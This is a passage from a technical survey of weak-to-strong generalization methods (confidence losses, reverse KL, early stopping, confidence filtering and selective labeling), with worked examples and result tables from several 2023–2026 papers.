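On photographs, where the ceiling was nearly 20 points above the supervisor, both confidence losses helped. On reviews, both did worse than naive finetuning. The fixed-weight loss lowered PGR from 31% to 17% for the Llama pair and from 53% to 27% for the Qwen pair. These drops amount to only 0.2 and 0.4 points of accuracy, because the whole gap between supervisor and ceiling was less than two points. The students had eight to fourteen times as many parameters as their supervisors but were hardly better at the task. How well this loss works should depend on the gap in accuracy, so the reviews count as a small gap despite the difference in size.

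Jeon and colleagues focused mainly on supervisors that label unfamiliar data, where the fixed confidence loss gave mixed results. Average accuracy over three image datasets rose from 46.8% with naive finetuning to 47.2%, but accuracy on one of the three, a set of satellite images, fell from 25.7% to 24.8%, further below the supervisor's 26.2%. For the Llama pair on reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, PGR fell from 11% to almost zero.

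Later tests do not always use the loss as OpenAI did. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the loss's weight as fixed and usually 0.5. OpenAI got its largest gain with a maximum weight of 0.75 and a gradual warm-up, so a disappointing result with a lower weight is not quite a failed replication.

### Reversing the loss

Another group of methods keeps the weak label as the only target and changes how the loss measures the distance to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on the order in which they are taken. For a yes/no question, the forward version is

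KL(w‖s) = w log(w/s) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − s)),

and the reverse version is

KL(s‖w) = s log(s/w) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − w)).

Forward KL differs from standard cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the student, so training with either gives the same updates. Forward KL averages over the supervisor's probabilities, while reverse KL averages over the student's.

With a weak label w = 0.3 and a student probability s = 0.8, forward KL is 0.58 and reverse KL is 0.53. On an isolated question, both reach zero only when s is also 0.3, but they push the student toward that value with different strengths. Reverse cross-entropy, −s log w − (1 − s) log(1 − w), equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy, which changes during training. The table shows how strongly the student's log-odds are pushed down when the weak label is 0.3.

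| Student's probability of yes | Forward KL or cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The standard loss pulls hardest on a student that confidently disagrees with the supervisor. The reverse losses barely move such a student, so they preserve its confident disagreements, whether right or wrong. Unlike the auxiliary confidence loss, however, they never push the student away from the supervisor's label. Reverse cross-entropy is even lowest when the student is completely certain of the supervisor's answer. Its pull is proportional to the supervisor's log-odds, so a label of exactly 0.5 has no effect, whereas the standard loss would pull the student towards 0.5.

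A second difference appears when the student cannot tell similar questions apart and so must give them all the same answer. Suppose three such questions have weak labels of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.15. Under forward KL, the best single answer is the plain average, 0.48, so the student answers no. Under reverse KL, the best single answer is the average of the log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61, so the student answers yes because the one very confident label outweighs the two moderate ones. This helps if the supervisor is usually right when it is confident, and hurts if many of its confident labels are wrong.

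Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argued for the reverse losses because forward KL makes the student match even the teacher's small probabilities. These carry information when a good teacher looks at a picture of a cat and gives "tiger" a higher probability than "dog", but a weak teacher's small probabilities may be mostly noise. They also proved that a student trained with reverse KL improves on its supervisor by at least the remaining divergence between the two. This result is a version of the misfit bound and needs similar assumptions, so it applies most naturally when training changes only the last layer.

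Yao and colleagues tested the reverse losses on public preference data about harmless and helpful replies, with GPT-2 models supervising larger GPT-2 models. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the standard version in 10. With Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings, which is about what chance would give. Yao and colleagues suggested that Pythia supervisors produce cleaner labels, so the reverse losses' resistance to noise helps less. That may be right, and it would mean that the advantage shrinks as supervisors improve. Their tasks had only two possible answers, so they did not test the argument about cats and tigers.

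*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives theoretical support for part of the case. It finds that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty, as expected from a loss whose gradient vanishes when the supervisor's probability is 0.5, and reports better results from combining it with the standard loss. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) extends the comparison to six divergences and adds artificial label noise. At a noise level of about 0.5, a student trained on the weak labels could do worse than random guessing.

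Since the reverse losses only weaken the pull of a label and the confidence loss adds a push against it, it makes sense to use both. Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data, replacing the standard cross-entropy in the 2023 loss with the reverse version:

(1 − a) · (reverse cross-entropy) + a · CE(s, h).

The combination consistently beat the ordinary confidence loss, which was only slightly better than no confidence term. They set a to 0.2 because they worried that, with batches of 16, the confidence term would make training unstable. At that weight, the ordinary confidence loss lets a student resist only a supervisor that is nearly undecided. By the condition in the earlier worked example, a student leaning towards yes can keep its answer only if the weak label is above 0.375. It remains open whether reverse cross-entropy would still add anything at OpenAI's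 weight of 0.75.

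## Can training be stopped before the student learns the supervisor's errors?

Burns and colleagues found that students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate early in training and then less accurate, before they had seen any example twice. This happened in reward modelling and on the language tasks. Stopping at the peak would let the student keep what it had learned about the task and avoid some of the supervisor's errors, but the peak is hard to find without correct answers to test against.

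### Accuracy can peak within the first pass

In the reward-modelling runs, each student made one pass through the training data. Accuracy typically rose throughout the pass when supervisor and student were close in size, but when they were far apart, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end.

The student must have learned a general habit from the supervisor, because every batch in a first pass is new to it and memorised examples therefore can't explain the decline. For example, if a small reward model tends to prefer the longer of two replies, each new batch gives the student more evidence for that preference, which it then applies to test questions. More labels from the same supervisor would strengthen this habit, even though more data usually reduces memorisation.

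### How much a well-timed stop would recover

Burns and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the student saved during training. Ground-truth early stopping picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on correct labels. They called this "cheating" because the problem assumes that nobody has those labels. Weak-label early stopping picks the checkpoint that agrees most with held-out weak labels, so it can be used without correct labels. The table shows the gain in PGR, in points, from ground-truth early stopping over the alternatives.

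| Task and loss | Model pairs | Compared with | Approximate gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, standard loss | All | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks, standard loss | All | Weak-label stopping | 10 points |
| Language tasks, standard loss | Large gaps | Weak-label stopping | 15 points |
| Language tasks, confidence loss | Large gaps | Weak-label stopping | 5 points |
| Reward modelling, standard loss | All | End of training | 5 points |

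The first two rows imply that weak-label stopping recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap between supervisor and ceiling than training to the end did. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, that is 1.5 points of accuracy, and perfect timing would add another 3.

The third and fourth rows suggest that the confidence loss prevents much of the late decline. But it must also help in some other way, because it raised median PGR by about 55 points for the most unequal pair of models, while stopping at the best time added only about 15 points for large gaps in general. Early stopping can at most preserve the best checkpoint of a run, and even at that checkpoint a naively finetuned student is still far from its ceiling.

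On reward modelling, 5 points is a large relative gain, because PGR was usually only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also combined ground-truth stopping with extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. The combination reached a PGR of roughly 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. Choosing those checkpoints required the human preferences, so this figure is an estimate of what a good stopping rule could achieve on reward modelling.

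All these gains may be slightly too high. Burns and colleagues noted that noise in their evaluations could inflate the best accuracy in a run. With 1,000 test questions, for example, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the highest of many measurements tends to be slightly above the true peak. Much of this error cancels in comparisons between checkpoints because they all answer the same questions, but some remains.

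### Which of the 2023 results already used early stopping

Of the three main tasks, only the language runs used weak-label stopping. The "naive" language results therefore already include its small benefit, and the gains from the confidence loss are in addition to that. According to the paper's appendix, the language runs lasted up to two passes through the data, reward modelling one and chess five. Some of the poor chess results may reflect overtraining. The experiments that trained only a linear classifier on a frozen model also used weak-label stopping, over up to 200 passes.

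The main text contradicts the appendix about early stopping. It says that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors despite "not using early stopping", but its main evidence comes from the language tasks, where the appendix reports early stopping. If the appendix is right, some of the larger students may have copied fewer errors because their training ended sooner. The conclusion probably still holds, because larger students also agreed less with the supervisor on chess and reward modelling, where the appendix reports no early stopping. Weak-label stopping also selects the checkpoint that agrees most with the supervisor, so it should work against the trend.

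### Why held-out weak labels can't show the peak

Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 held-out questions right and 30 wrong, and its mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn. The table shows an invented student's results at four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Supervisor's right answers kept | Supervisor's errors corrected | True accuracy | Agreement with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 18 | 73% | 67% |
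| 2 | 62 | 19 | 81% | 73% |
| 3 | 65 | 12 | 77% | 83% |
| 4 | 68 | 5 | 73% | 93% |

Stopping at the highest accuracy on ground-truth labels would select checkpoint 2, while stopping at the highest agreement with the weak labels would select checkpoint 4. Between these checkpoints, the student learns 6 more of the supervisor's correct answers and copies 14 more of its errors. Both changes raise agreement, which increases by 20 points even though true accuracy falls by 8. If the ceiling is 90%, performance gap recovered (PGR) falls from 0.55 to 0.15.

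A larger validation set with weak labels would only measure the student's agreement with the supervisor more precisely. Someone who had only those labels would think the student was still improving. Even a small set of trusted labels could in principle reveal the decline in accuracy, but the original problem assumes that only weak labels are available.

Random errors are different. If each held-out label is wrong with probability e, whatever the question, then the student's expected agreement is

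agreement = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy.

With e = 0.3, a student at 81% accuracy agrees with about 62% of the labels, and a student at 73% agrees with about 59%. The more accurate student always agrees with more labels, as long as fewer than half of them are wrong. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaks would then find the peak in true accuracy, given enough held-out questions.

A real small model probably makes both kinds of error. Weak-label stopping can detect when a student is memorising accidental features of its training examples, because this lowers its agreement with the weak labels on new questions. That may explain the 5-point gain on the language tasks, since those runs could include a second pass over the training examples. But weak-label stopping can't detect when the student is learning the supervisor's habits.

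### A student that cannot fit the errors

Early stopping would be unnecessary if the student could never fit the supervisor's errors, however long it trained. For this case, Charikar and colleagues proved that the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it still disagrees with the weak labels after training. The proof requires training to finish, so it doesn't justify stopping early, even though stopping early also leaves more disagreement.

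Let w be the supervisor's prediction, s the student's and g the truth. Averaging over all inputs,

mean of (w − g)² = mean of (s − g)² + mean of (w − s)² + 2 × mean of (g − s)(s − w).

The left side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the student's error and its disagreement with the supervisor. The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving the student slightly towards the truth would also bring it closer to the supervisor, but training has already found the allowed function closest to the supervisor. Dropping the last term therefore gives the bound.

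Besides the squared error and the convex set described earlier, this argument assumes that the truth is one of the allowed functions and that training finds the best fit to the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs. Charikar and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions, which added error terms to the result. One grows with the distance between the truth and the student's best possible function. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of training examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data. The argument assumes nothing about the supervisor.

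If training stops early, the bound can fail badly. Suppose a single question has a true answer of 1 and a weak label of 0.7, and the student can output any number. The supervisor's squared error is 0.09. A student that starts at 0 and stops at 0.1 has a squared disagreement of 0.36 with the supervisor, so the bound would put its error at −0.27 at most, which is impossible. Its real error is 0.81. If pretraining had instead left the student at 0.9 and it stopped there, its error would be only 0.01. With enough training, both students would end at 0.7. They disagree with the supervisor because they stopped before then, but only the second is more accurate than the supervisor.

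Charikar and colleagues suggested using the bound to choose between supervisors after training a student on each one's labels, picking the supervisor with the smallest error minus student disagreement. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 0.30 and its student's disagreement is 0.12, while supervisor B has an error of 0.25 and its student's disagreement is 0.04. The bound is 0.18 with A and 0.21 with B, so A gives the better guarantee even though it is less accurate. In their regression experiments, the student's actual gain over its supervisor was close to the disagreement.

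*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* requires, roughly, that the student's predictions are close to an average over the supervisors that could have trained it, rather than requiring a convex set. This averaging would cancel errors specific to one supervisor, but not errors that all the supervisors share.

### A student that has not fitted the errors yet

A student that can copy its supervisor can still outperform it for a while if it learns the task faster than the errors. For example, suppose the truth depends on a feature with variance 1, and the supervisor's error depends on an unrelated feature with variance 0.1. A linear student trained by gradient descent on squared error, with weights starting at zero, learns a fraction 1 − exp(−vt) of whatever depends on a feature with variance v, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

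| Training time t | Share of the truth learned | Share of the supervisor's error learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 50 | 100% | 99% |

At t = 5, the student has learned almost all of the truth, and its squared error is about 15% of the supervisor's. By t = 50, it nearly matches the supervisor, errors included. If the two variances were swapped, the student would learn the errors first, and stopping early would leave it with the mistakes and little of the task. Early stopping therefore depends on the errors being slower to learn than the task. This condition failed when Burns and colleagues put the errors on the longest prompts, because students learned that pattern quickly.

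*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also shows the benefit of early stopping. It studies two-layer networks in which only the top layer is trained and the student has many more units in its fixed bottom layer than the teacher. Early stopping allows the student to outperform the teacher, even though it sees only the teacher's labels.

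Medvedev and colleagues also proved limits that hold for a much broader class of models, including students with better pretrained features. In these models, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. Even if training stops at the best time, a strong student can't reach a small error when its teacher is only slightly better than chance.

A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, can act like early stopping in linear models because both limit learning from low-variance features the most. The result in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* relies on such a penalty. In an earlier analysis of linear regression without the penalty, the student could beat its teacher but not improve the rate at which error falls with more data.

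These models all keep the student's features fixed, whereas full finetuning changes them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. Each input resembles a picture made of patches. Some patches are noise, and the rest contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that has to guess when an input contains only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds of signal.

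Suppose 40 of 100 pictures show only easy signals, 40 show both easy and hard signals, and 20 show only hard ones. The supervisor labels the first 80 correctly from the easy signals and guesses right on about 10 of the rest. The student learns what the hard signals mean from the 40 pictures that show both, because their labels are correct. It can then correct the supervisor's wrong guesses on the last 20. This works only if enough pictures contain both kinds of signal.

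Oh and colleagues proved that with abundant data, the student can reach almost zero test error while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of its training labels. In their experiments, when training continued until the student fitted every label, its test error rose close to the supervisor's. The proof covers the early phase of low error, but the later rise was only observed experimentally in this artificial setting.

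Oh and colleagues found different results when data was scarce. The student then fits the wrong labels by memorising noise in individual examples, but it may still do well on new ones, which is called benign overfitting. Whether the overfitting is benign or harmful depends on the amount of data. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) also finds that a student that fits all its labels either succeeds or ends up guessing at random, even though the supervisor's labels are close to random guesses in both cases.

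Early stopping is therefore not always necessary. The success of a student with a nearly random supervisor is compatible with the limits that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because the two papers study different models. Neither paper shows how to tell which kind of model a finetuned language model resembles. OpenAI's curves suggest that the student's remaining inability to fit the errors protects it only partly, at least when the gap between student and supervisor is large.

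### What happens when students train for longer

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, addressed training length with both a bound and an experiment. They measured error and disagreement by KL divergence. If D is the divergence between supervisor and student, then

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D,

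where C is a positive constant. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and C is 1. With D = 0.04, the student's error can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. With D = 0.01, the range is 0.20 to 0.40. As training reduces the disagreement, it also reduces how much better or worse than the supervisor the student can be.

Unlike the result of Charikar and colleagues, this bound does not need a convex set of functions, but it is much weaker, because disagreement makes an improvement possible without guaranteeing one. It also can't be used to find the best moment to stop, since the range is equally wide in both directions.

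Yao and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For yes/no questions, the student's expected calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − exp(−D)). With D = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.10. A student that copies its supervisor closely will therefore be about as well or as poorly calibrated as the supervisor.

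The experiment used human preferences about harmless replies, with 4,000 examples for weak supervision. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones, and Pythia-70M supervised Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. With more passes through the data, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, but their calibration error also fell. For these students, stopping earlier would have given more correct answers but less trustworthy confidence scores. That matters if someone later uses a student's confidence to select which of its labels to train another model on.

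The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the weak labels. But copying the supervisor perfectly would have given 90.95%, so GPT-2-XL must also have made errors of its own. Memorisation is a likely cause because the model trained repeatedly on only 4,000 examples. The experiment supports the advice not to train for too long, but it doesn't distinguish memorising individual labels from learning the supervisor's habits as clearly as OpenAI's single-pass curves do. Both supervisors were also more than 90% accurate, which left the students little room to improve.

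### Other ways to restrain the student

Since early stopping works by limiting how far the student moves from its pretrained state, other limits on training might be expected to help too. But weight decay, dropout, low-rank updates and a noise-robust loss did not, as described earlier. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues also found no improvement from three other methods:

- A moving average of the student's weights over the course of training.
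- Training a linear classifier on the frozen model first and then finetuning every layer, so that the early updates would do less damage to the pretrained representations.
- Asking the student to rephrase each question, with a penalty for answering the two versions differently. They tested this on a selected subset of the language datasets.

Most of these restraints limit how much the student can change or how closely it can fit its labels, regardless of whether a change teaches the task or an error. A low-rank update, for example, may have enough capacity to learn a simple error such as preferring longer replies.

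The noise-robust loss, generalised cross-entropy, is more selective because it reduces the influence of labels to which the student gives low probability. If p is the student's probability for the labelled answer, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label with probability 80% keeps about 86% of its cross-entropy gradient, and a label with probability 20% keeps about 32%. Unlike the confidence loss, generalised cross-entropy can never push the student away from a label.

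They also added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make the supervisor harder to imitate. The students imitated it less well, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve. Reducing imitation evidently doesn't help enough if the student also learns less about the task.

Burns and colleagues suggested that restraints could matter more for a student that fits weak labels more easily than theirs did.

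The student may still represent the right answer internally after it has learned to give some wrong ones. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the activations of large models. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original pretrained models and 78% on models that had first been finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Finetuning on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, and the classifiers were noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned students' own answers.

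## Does discarding low-confidence labels help?

Confidence filtering changes the training data rather than the loss or the length of training. The experimenter ranks the weak labels by how sure the supervisor was, drops the least confident ones and trains the student on the rest. For a yes/no question with weak label w, the supervisor's confidence is the larger of w and 1 − w, so a label of 0.05 is as confident as one of 0.95. The aim is to raise purity, the share of retained labels that are correct.

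### What the filter throws away

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 questions with 75% accuracy, and the 2,000 labels it is most confident about are 90% correct.

| Labels | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 75% |
| The 2,000 kept | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| The 8,000 discarded | 5,700 | 2,300 | 71% |

The filter removes 92% of the wrong labels but also discards 5,700 correct ones. The discarded labels are only slightly less accurate than the full set.

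If the errors are random, discarding low-confidence labels loses more than it gains. Xu, James and Ryu note in *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) that, under a classical rule for random noise, a label that is wrong with probability e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a correct label. The full set is then worth about 2,500 correct labels and the filtered set about 1,280. Even if all 2,000 retained labels were correct, they would be worth less than the full set.

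More generally, keeping a fraction f of the labels and raising their accuracy from a to p pays under this rule only if

f(2p − 1)² > (2a − 1)².

If the filter keeps 20% of the labels (f = 0.2) and the supervisor is 60% accurate, more than 72% of the kept labels have to be correct for filtering to help, which a reasonable filter might achieve. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, about 95% have to be correct. Above about 72% supervisor accuracy, keeping only 20% of the labels doesn't help even if all of them are correct.

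Filtering is more attractive when the supervisor's errors are systematic, because they don't average out with more labels. But the filter can remove these errors only if the supervisor has low confidence when it makes them. If a small reward model favors the longer of two replies with high confidence, the filter keeps the labels that wrongly favor the longer reply and discards correct labels that have low confidence.

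To keep the best fifth of a supervisor's labels, an experimenter needs confidence scores that rank the labels well, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose a supervisor reports 99% confidence on questions where it is right 90% of the time, and 80% where it is right 60% of the time. It is badly calibrated, but its most confident labels are still its most accurate. A supervisor that reports 75% confidence on every question and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a filter can't use its confidence to choose among labels. Calibration becomes important when the experimenter wants to know how accurate the retained labels are without checking them against ground truth.

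Soft labels also partly do what a filter does, because they give low-confidence examples less influence on the student. When the student predicts 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient on its log-odds has magnitude 0.05 for a weak label of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for a label of 0.95. Hard labels and written solutions don't reduce the influence of low-confidence examples in this way.

### OpenAI's test of confidence thresholds

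Burns and colleagues trained students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. Selecting within each class keeps the training set from being mostly "no" when the supervisor is more confident in its "no" answers. They found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so poor confidence estimates were probably not the main obstacle.

The filter helped only when the labels were very bad, for example 60% correct, and stopped being useful once label accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. This was true for both the language tasks and chess. These experiments were preliminary, with little tuning, and the paper gives no scores for them.

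The break-even calculation predicts a similar pattern but can't fully explain it, because a real small model's errors aren't random. A filter this strict also changes which questions the student sees.

### The retained questions are easier

A small model tends to be most confident on questions that are easy for it, so discarding its low-confidence labels removes many of the hard questions. The student then has to learn to answer hard questions from easy examples. To study this problem separately from label errors, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy examples with correct labels and tested them on harder ones, which they called easy-to-hard generalization.

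The chess puzzles have difficulty ratings from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, so puzzles that strong players fail to solve get high ratings. Burns and colleagues varied the upper limit for easy training puzzles from 800 to 1300 and counted puzzles above 2000 as hard. They finetuned on 50,000 puzzles from each group, except at the 800 limit, where only 25,000 easy puzzles were available.

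Training on easy puzzles with correct labels improved average accuracy over the same model without finetuning. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range. But finetuning did not help on the hard puzzles, where accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard the puzzles were for the models. They reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, but the models had to predict only the first move, and a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a language model.

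For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined difficulty by model size. They trained models of several sizes on ground truth and recorded which held-out questions each one answered correctly. A question's difficulty was the smallest size at which that model and every larger one answered correctly. If only the second of four models got a question wrong, the question's difficulty was the third model's size.

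They then trained on questions up to a given difficulty, always with correct labels and the same number of examples. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they included harder questions. Filtering out hard questions can therefore lower accuracy even when the remaining labels are all correct and the number of examples is unchanged. The loss was not always large, because big models trained on easy examples often did well. For small models, accuracy eventually fell when the training questions became too hard for them to fit.

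A third test used GPT-4 to judge which of two questions was easier, then combined many of these comparisons into difficulty ratings. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions gave good preliminary results. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the added context could make them easier for small models. Burns and colleagues warned that noisy ratings might have made the generalization look better than it was. A noisy "easy" set contains some hard questions, and training on those would help the student.

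### Filtering, then asking the student

If filtering removes hard questions that the student needs, one remedy is to put them back with better answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried this on two sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers, the primary-school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervised a 67-billion-parameter one.

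A written solution has no single probability of "yes", so they measured confidence by self-consistency. The supervisor wrote ten solutions to each problem, and if seven ended in the same answer, that answer had a confidence of 70%. In the first stage, they finetuned the student on solutions whose answers reached a confidence threshold. In the second, the finetuned student answered the discarded problems, and they kept only the answers it gave consistently enough. They then finetuned a fresh copy of the strong model on the first training set plus these answers.

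The table gives test accuracy in percent. The best two-stage result is the highest among all the combinations of thresholds they tried.

| Training labels | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor itself | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 11.4 |
| No filter | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| First stage, 30% threshold | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| First stage, 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
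| First stage, 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| First stage, 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| Best two-stage result | 81.5 | 35.2 | 72.9 | 21.8 |
| Strong ceiling | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

Filtering helped substantially in all four settings, but the best threshold varied widely. On MATH, DeepSeek did best with the loosest filter, and at a 90% threshold its student was barely better than the supervisor. Llama did best on MATH with a 70% threshold, and requiring all ten solutions to agree reduced its accuracy to 22.6%, below the supervisor's.

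Shi and colleagues attributed the decline at strict thresholds to easier and less varied problems. As they raised the threshold on MATH, the average difficulty of the retained problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Their explanation is plausible, but a strict filter also leaves fewer examples, and unlike Burns and colleagues, they don't report a comparison that holds the number of examples fixed.

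Some of the benefit probably came from voting rather than filtering. The first stage uses the most common of ten answers, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt, while the unfiltered baseline appears to use the supervisor's answers without voting. At the 30% threshold, the filter drops a problem only if no answer appears at least three times. That can't remove many GSM8K problems for a supervisor with 75% accuracy, yet the first stage produced 4.2 points of the Llama student's total 5.1-point gain. A run with voting and no filter would show how much each contributes. On MATH, voting can't explain the Llama result, because the 30% threshold gave no improvement but stricter ones did.

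The second stage was less reliable than the best results suggest. Llama improved on GSM8K with all 16 combinations of thresholds, but on MATH with only 4 of 15. DeepSeek improved with 12 of 16 on GSM8K and 8 of 13 on MATH. In a test with Llama on GSM8K, adding all of the student's new answers without filtering them lowered accuracy at three of the four first-stage thresholds and left it unchanged at the fourth.

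In three of the four settings, the best student exceeded the strong ceiling, so PGR was above 100%. For Llama on GSM8K, PGR was 120%, but the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 5.6 points, so the student finished 1.1 points above the ceiling, about one standard error with 1,319 test questions. The ceiling model was also trained on the dataset's own solutions, which may teach a language model less well than another model's detailed working.

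Choosing the best threshold by test accuracy exaggerates the results further, as ground-truth early stopping does. On MATH, most scores come from 500 questions. When Shi and colleagues retested their best DeepSeek student on about 5,000, its accuracy fell from 21.8% to 20.9% and its PGR from 127% to 107%. The gain over naive finetuning is too large to come only from picking the best threshold, but a developer without ground truth would not know which threshold to use.

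Another test used yes/no science questions from the SciQ dataset, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. The supervisor's accuracy was 83.8%, above the range where OpenAI's filter had stopped helping. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 88.6% with naive finetuning, 89.4% after the first stage and 89.7% after the second. The corresponding scores for a 7-billion-parameter student were 87.3%, 87.7% and 87.9%. Both students improved at each stage, but the gains were much smaller than those in mathematics.

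### Replacing labels the student does not need

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (November 2025) replaces a weak label with the student's own answer when the student probably knows the answer, rather than when the supervisor's confidence is low. Every question stays in the training set, so this selection can't make the set easier.

The method adds a second output to the student, called P(IK) for "I know", which estimates the probability that the student can answer a question correctly. The student first answers questions from another dataset with known answers, in most experiments ARC's science exam questions, and then learns to predict which of its answers were correct. On the target task, the student labels the questions whose P(IK) is above 0.8, and the supervisor labels the others.

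The method then adjusts the remaining weak labels towards the labels of similar questions. It measures similarity by comparing the student's internal representations, and gives closer questions more weight:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels in the batch.

If the weak label is 0.3 and the average is 0.9, the new label is 0.36. The adjustment cannot move a label by more than 0.1, so it can turn a "no" into a "yes" only when the supervisor was close to undecided. It resembles the neighbour effect in Lang and colleagues' theory, but it acts on the labels before the student trains on them.

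The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The tasks were SciQ, BoolQ (reading comprehension) and CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about short passages). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
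| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method scored highest in all six cases, even when compared with four other losses not shown in the table. Some margins were tiny. For example, on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, a student trained with a loss based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between predictions, scored 83.3%.

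The comparison is also uneven, because the selective method learns from correct ARC labels and the other methods do not, so only part of its advantage comes from choosing labels selectively. In an ablation with the Qwen supervisor, the student trained on the P(IK) task but still took all its target labels from the supervisor. Its accuracy was 90.0% on SciQ, 82.6% on BoolQ and 82.3% on CosmosQA. This was about three quarters of the full method's gain over naive finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA, and choosing labels selectively added the rest.

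The approach depends on P(IK) carrying over to new tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measures this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a question the student can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't, so random scores would give 50%.

| Test questions | P(IK) trained on the same task | P(IK) trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 79.0% |
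| CosmosQA | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The predictors transferred well to other science questions and moderately well to reading tasks. On GSM8K, the predictor trained on ARC was no better than chance, so a student using it there would replace weak labels with its own answers almost regardless of whether it knew the correct ones. The paper describes these results as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties, which is fair for the reading tasks but not for mathematics.

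### Filtering next to a few trusted labels

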